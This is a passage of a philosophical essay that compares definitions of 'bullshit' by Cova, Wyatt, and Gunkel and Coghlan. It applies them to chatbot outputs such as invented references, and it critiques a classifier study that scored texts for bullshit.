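In this example, the wife's question presumably matters to her and the reply gives her new information, so Cova must think that an interesting contribution requires more than that. Otherwise, the stranger's honest mistake in reading out a bus time from an old timetable would be bullshit, because he also gives new information in answer to a question that matters, and a quick search would show that he is wrong. But if more is required, we need to know what makes five invented article titles interesting. A reasonable answer is that a list of articles exactly on the user's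 topic seems to save the user an afternoon in the library, so it appears to contribute much more than a bus time does. The line is still vague, and Cova's definition is easier to apply to pompous text than to plain falsehoods.

Cova also applies his definition to a case from the philosopher Andrew Aberdein. A man tells a critically injured person that help is on its way. He has no idea whether it is but wants to keep her spirits up. Aberdein denies that this is bullshit, but Cova says it definitely is. Yet if an ambulance really were coming and a call to the emergency services would confirm it, the claim would survive closer inspection, so by Cova's own definition it would not be bullshit. His confident verdict seems to depend on the man's ignorance, which is a fact about how he came to make the claim.

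### How bullshit spreads

Cova thinks a definition of bullshit should also help explain why there is so much of it. His example is the academic reference letter. Professors who care about truth in their research write wildly exaggerated letters because these attract more attention, and a plain letter would put their students at a disadvantage. Cova thinks this explains the exaggeration better than indifference to truth does, since most of these professors dislike the practice.

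Cova also argues that bullshit discourages inquiry because people enjoy it and would enjoy it less if they checked it. He cites studies in which people who found randomly generated sentences more profound also reported being more moved by them. The studies support the claim about enjoyment, but they did not measure whether people avoided checking the sentences to keep enjoying them.

### Cova on the act of bullshitting

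Cova rejects defining bullshitting as producing bullshit on purpose, because people can bullshit without producing any bullshit. A fake expert may memorise a few facts that any second-year student would know and recite them to an audience that has never heard them. The facts are true and interesting to the audience, but he is using them to seem far more knowledgeable than he is. A perfume advertisement may consist of beautiful, puzzling images and contain no claims, yet viewers feel that the advertiser is bullshitting them.

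Cova therefore defines bullshitting by the speaker's attitude. Someone is bullshitting when she communicates with an audience and:

- she cares more about the general impression she makes than about which particular propositions the audience comes to believe; and
- she is aware that she has no good reason to think that what she presents or hints at warrants the impression.

Under the awareness condition, honest people who want to make a good impression don't count as bullshitters. A job applicant with real achievements may care mainly about impressing the employer, but she isn't bullshitting if her achievements justify the impression. The impression that bullshit creates need not be flattering. Cova mentions Vladimir Putin's description of the invasion of Ukraine as a "special military operation", which made the invasion sound less serious.

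Cova's theory therefore defines bullshit by the output and bullshitting by the process that produces it. The trainee with the pompous menu produces bullshit but is not bullshitting, because he thinks the descriptions are normal. This distinction works well for people, but Wyatt points out that applying the definition of bullshitting to language models would imply that they can communicate, be concerned about things and be aware of things, all of which are highly contentious.

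### The case for judging a model's output

Gunkel and Coghlan argued in 2025 that critics should judge a model by its output. Wyatt sets out three reasons they give for preferring this approach to the view that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter.

Their most distinctive reason concerns models that developers have tuned to give correct answers. These models appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading and does little to explain why some of their replies are bullshit. An output-based account can explain this by pointing to flaws in the replies, which Gunkel and Coghlan list as falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness and pseudo-profundity.

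They also favor judging the output because doing so avoids treating the model as a person and lets a critic distinguish an invented list of articles from useful feedback.

Wyatt accepts that these reasons are not decisive. A more sophisticated process-based account might explain why only some replies are bullshit, and the account based on careless procedure partly does so. The reasons also don't refute the claim about soft bullshit, since a model could give useful feedback without any concern for truth. Gunkel and Coghlan's case is better understood as advice about which concept is more useful, and it is good advice for users, who want to know which replies to rely on.

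### Wyatt's shorter definition

Gunkel and Coghlan did not develop a detailed account of their own. Wyatt tried to supply one in July 2026, in a talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in Hamilton, New Zealand. The talk is not a full published article, and it leaves some details open.

Wyatt thinks Cova is broadly right but finds Cova's definition too complicated. He proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition does not mention interest or a competent inquirer.

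He lists features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit, such as being meaningless, trivial, vague, misleading, inaccurate or fabricated. Under the definition, each of these tends to stop an assertion from helping. They are not separate conditions, so an inaccurate assertion may not be bullshit. For example, if a student needs to know which decade the Berlin Wall opened in, the answer "1988" gives her the right decade even though the year is wrong.

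Wyatt adapts the cartoon about the sardines. Shane, a New Zealander who speaks little French, points at random to a line on a menu in Nice and asks what it is. The waiter replies in English that it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. Shane orders it and is very disappointed. According to Wyatt, Shane wants to find out whether anything on the menu is appetising and affordable so that he can decide what to order. The waiter's answer doesn't help him do this, and it misleads him into expecting something elaborate.

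But the answer does help a little. "Prince of the Seas" suggests fish or shellfish, and if Shane were allergic to fish, the answer might have saved him from a serious mistake. It is truth-tracking, which is why Cova was interested in such names. Wyatt could say that the answer did more harm than good, but his definition requires that it further *no* aim, and an answer can further some aim without helping on balance. Cova avoids the problem by comparing how much a claim seems to contribute with how much it does. An account without this comparison has trouble with text that is inflated but slightly informative.

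Wyatt's definition is also too broad in some cases. The scientist's bold hypothesis may not further any of the research's aims. Wyatt could reply that disproving a hypothesis is progress because it rules something out. That is often true, but much of the progress is due to the colleague's experiment, and nobody learns anything from some careful mistakes. Suppose a doctor makes a reasonable diagnosis from a blood test, not knowing that the laboratory has mixed up two samples. Her diagnosis brings the patient no closer to knowing what is wrong with him, so it is bullshit by Wyatt's definition, although nobody would call it that. Cova's definition avoids this result, provided that a basic check would not have revealed the mix-up.

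Lies raise a similar problem. The husband's story about lunch with Bob does not help his wife find out where he was, so Wyatt's definition counts it as bullshit, along with nearly every other lie told in answer to a question. Cova made his account more complicated to avoid results like these.

### Whether a model makes assertions

Wyatt describes his account as entirely output-based, but his definition applies only to assertions that are "offered" as contributions, and asserting and offering are ordinarily things people do. He objects to Cova's account of bullshitting partly because it implies that models engage in communicative acts, but assertion is also a communicative act. If Fisher is right that saying anything requires the right kind of intentions, and models have none, then a model asserts nothing. None of its replies, including the invented references, would be bullshit by Wyatt's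 definition.

One way to avoid this result is to attribute the assertion to the company that runs the chatbot. This is plausible for a fixed message that the company wrote, such as a greeting, but much less plausible for a reply that nobody at the company has seen, especially if the company warns users that replies may be wrong. It would be strange to say that a company offering a service asserts every sentence the service produces.

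Assertion can also be defined by its social function of conveying truth, as in the basic accounts that Kotzee describes. People use chatbots' factual replies for this purpose, so the replies could count as assertions even if the model has no intentions. But we can also ask people to defend or withdraw their assertions. A chatbot can produce an apology or correction, but whether it thereby takes responsibility for the original claim is as disputed as whether it has intentions. Someone who thinks responsibility is essential to assertion will not accept the functional definition.

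We could more simply leave assertion out of the definition and apply it to any sentence that a reader would reasonably take as a contribution to her inquiry. Cova's definition already allows this, because it covers a claim that merely *appears* to be an interesting contribution, whether or not anyone presented it as one. Stones that happened to spell "The bus leaves at four" on a beach would not be bullshit, because a passer-by would have no reason to treat them as an answer. A chatbot's user does have a reason to treat its reply as an answer, because the reply appears directly below her question in a program meant to answer questions.

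With this change, the account can apply even if the model is not a speaker, but only in a setting, created by people, where readers expect answers.

### Counting how often a process fails

Wyatt also offers a definition of bullshitting meant to fit language models. He calls a process "bullshit-conducive" if it produces bullshit more often than not, and says that anything running such a process is bullshitting. His human examples are speculating about subjects one knows little about, drafting an insincere diversity statement for a job application that requires one, and writing a script for a car commercial. Under this definition, a speculator who happens to say something useful is still bullshitting, while a careful process may occasionally produce bullshit without counting as bullshitting.

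Whether a process usually produces bullshit depends on which replies we count together. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. Of these, 800 concern well-documented facts, and 5% of the answers are bullshit. The other 200 ask for references on obscure subjects, and 70% of the answers are bullshit. These invented figures give the following results:

| Process | Answers | Bullshit | Rate | More often than not? |
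|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering all questions | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | No |
| Answering questions about well-documented facts | 800 | 40 | 5% | No |
| Supplying references on obscure subjects | 200 | 140 | 70% | Yes |

If the process is answering questions, the chatbot never bullshits, even when it invents a list of articles. If the process is supplying references, it bullshits 200 times, including the 60 times when its references are good.

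The overall rate also depends on what other people ask. If only 300 of the questions were about well-documented facts and 700 were requests for references, there would be 15 + 490 = 505 bullshit answers, or 50.5%. The chatbot would then be bullshitting even when it correctly answered a question about the Berlin Wall, although neither the model nor that answer had changed.

This is the generality problem, which also affects accounts based on careless procedure. Wyatt gives no rule for grouping replies. In practice, a user could choose the narrowest group that she can recognise from her own request and that has a measured error rate. "Requests for references" might be such a group, and a 70% failure rate would be a good reason not to trust the list. She can use this rule to decide how much to trust a reply, but not to establish that the model was bullshitting, since a different group might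 suit a different user.

"More often than not" is also a strange threshold. If a chatbot invented 45% of its reference lists, its users would still say it was bullshitting. The threshold can also cover honest research, since most of the ideas that researchers try in a difficult field may fail. If those failed ideas are bullshit, as they can be on Wyatt's definition, then the researchers are running a bullshit-conducive process.

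### Weak and strong senses of "bullshitter"

To decide whether models are bullshitters, Wyatt uses distinctions from the philosopher Michael Wreen, who compares bullshitters with smokers. In the weakest sense, a smoker is anyone who smokes on a particular occasion, and in a stronger sense, a smoker is someone disposed to smoke. Likewise, a bullshitter may be someone who produces bullshit once or someone disposed to produce it. Wreen adds corresponding senses for people who produce it deliberately, either once or habitually. Cohen's comparison with killers was similar, except that he did not count as a bullshitter someone who produces bullshit once by mistake.

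Wyatt sets aside the senses of "bullshit" that involve deliberate production and defines the remaining ones relative to a context. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles published between 2000 and 2025, and trained to always give a direct answer. A user asks it when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. The model has no information about her, so in this context it is disposed to produce bullshit. A second model, trained on a large collection of texts on early American history and answering only when it has the relevant information, is disposed to give the right year.

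Wyatt concludes that models are bullshitters relative to some contexts and not others, and in his summary of the talk he calls this "only a rather weak sense" of the word. The sense is very weak, because an entity needs only a disposition to produce *some* bullshit. The chatbot with a 5% failure rate on well-documented facts would qualify if the context were a day's work of 800 questions, and a good librarian might qualify over a long career. We can avoid this by describing the context more narrowly, but then we need to know how narrowly. The useful part of Wyatt's conclusion is the comparison between the two models, which identifies when each is likely to fail.

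### A meter for bullshit

If bullshit is a property of text, a computer might be able to detect it. In *The BS-Meter*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise it from wording alone. They collected 1,000 articles from the scientific journal *Nature*. For each one, they gave GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT then current, the title and the journal's instructions to authors, and asked it to write an article. GPT-4o had no access to the actual findings, so it invented data and filled in the rest with vague scientific prose.

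Trevisan and colleagues then trained two classifiers to tell the real articles from the invented ones. One used how often particular words occur, and the other used the contexts in which words appear. Both were 100% accurate on articles of this kind. An early version relied on the word "figure", which was common in the real articles and missing from ChatGPT's plain text, so the researchers removed such words. They combined the classifiers' scores into a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is most like *Nature*, 100 is most like the ChatGPT articles, and 50 is equally like both.

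They tried the meter on human writing and speech:

| Texts | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| British party manifestos, 1945–2005 | 45 | 49.36 |
| Transcripts of everyday British speech | 45 | 9.40 |
| Texts associated with "bullshit jobs" | 50 | 52.47 |
| Texts associated with other jobs | 50 | 28.87 |

"Bullshit jobs" is the anthropologist David Graeber's term for paid work so pointless that even the employee cannot justify it. The researchers chose texts such as chief executives' biographies and corporate mission statements to represent five types of such work. They compared these with texts such as repair instructions and job descriptions for laundry workers. Both differences in the table were statistically significant.

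The manifestos' average of 49.36 is almost exactly at the midpoint, so they were about as similar to *Nature* as to ChatGPT's articles, and the texts from bullshit jobs were only slightly above the midpoint. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' inference that "politicians talk like ChatGPT". Part of the gap between the manifestos and the comparison texts may also arise because the manifestos were polished for publication, whereas the comparison texts were transcripts of speech.

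The figures for jobs are also inconsistent. Each of the five types had ten texts in each group, so the averages for the types should average out to the overall scores of 52 for bullshit jobs and 29 for the others. They give about 46 and 26 instead, so at least some of the published numbers must be wrong. The texts for bullshit jobs score higher either way, although the difference was not statistically significant for one type, people who patch up problems that someone could fix permanently. The choice of texts also involved a lot of judgement. The comparison group included advice on building a wall, which another detector rated 84% likely to be AI-generated.

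The meter's main limitation is that it was trained to distinguish *Nature* articles from ChatGPT's imitations, which differ in style as well as in whether anyone did the research. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that it detects "some patterns of language use" and not necessarily the activity they have in mind. It could give a high score to a correct and useful explanation in ChatGPT's usual style, and a low score to a careful forgery in the style of *Nature*.

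Any detector that relied only on wording would have this limitation. Cova's closer inspection includes looking up facts, and both his definition and Wyatt's require a reader to compare the text with an inquiry. If a chatbot invented a list of articles that looked exactly like a genuine bibliography, a program would need to check a library catalogue to detect that the articles do not exist.

### Verdicts on the sample outputs

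The non-existent references are bullshit by Wyatt's definition, since they do not help the user find articles on homework and exam results. They are probably bullshit by Cova's too, because the list looks valuable but a few searches would show that it is worthless. If one of the five articles existed, the reply as a whole would further the user's aim, so it would not be bullshit by Wyatt's definition if we count it as a single contribution. His definition works better if we count each reference as a separate contribution, which would make the other four bullshit.

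The correct answer about the Berlin Wall is not bullshit on either account, because it contributes what it appears to. The same is true if a weaker model guessed the date correctly, since the user receives the same useful reply. Wyatt could still say that the weaker model was bullshitting if its answers to similar questions were usually wrong, whereas on an account based on careless procedure, the reply itself is bullshit. The difference matters to a user who has not yet checked the date, because an output-based account judges the reply by whether it was any good, which she can learn only by checking.

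The evasive reply about the job-subsidy policy is bullshit on both accounts if the user only wants to find out whether the policy reduced unemployment, because its remarks are true but do not bear on that question. If she also wanted to know what makes such policies hard to assess, the remark that unemployment has many causes would help slightly. Wyatt would then have to accept that at least that remark is not bullshit. Cova could still call the reply as a whole bullshit because it appears to assess the policy but offers only a few generalities.

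The line about attention is bullshit by Cova's definition if it is meaningless. He counts a statement as meaningless when competent speakers cannot conceive of any situation in which it would be true, and it is hard to say what would make it true that silence is a place where form remembers itself. Even if someone found a meaning for the line, it would probably be much less illuminating than it sounds. By Wyatt's definition, it is bullshit for the psychology student revising for an exam but not for the meditation teacher who builds a lesson on it.

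The inflated summary is the closest of the five to Cova's menu. "A strategic realignment of the team's temporal commitments" sounds like an important decision, but anyone who reads the note will find that a meeting has moved by a day. The summary is clearly bullshit by Cova's definition. By Wyatt's, it is bullshit only if it furthers no aim at all. That may be true for the user who pasted in the note, because she wanted something shorter and clearer. But a colleague who had not seen the note would learn from the summary that the schedule had changed and might check it, so for him the summary isn't bullshit by Wyatt's definition, although it is just as pompous.
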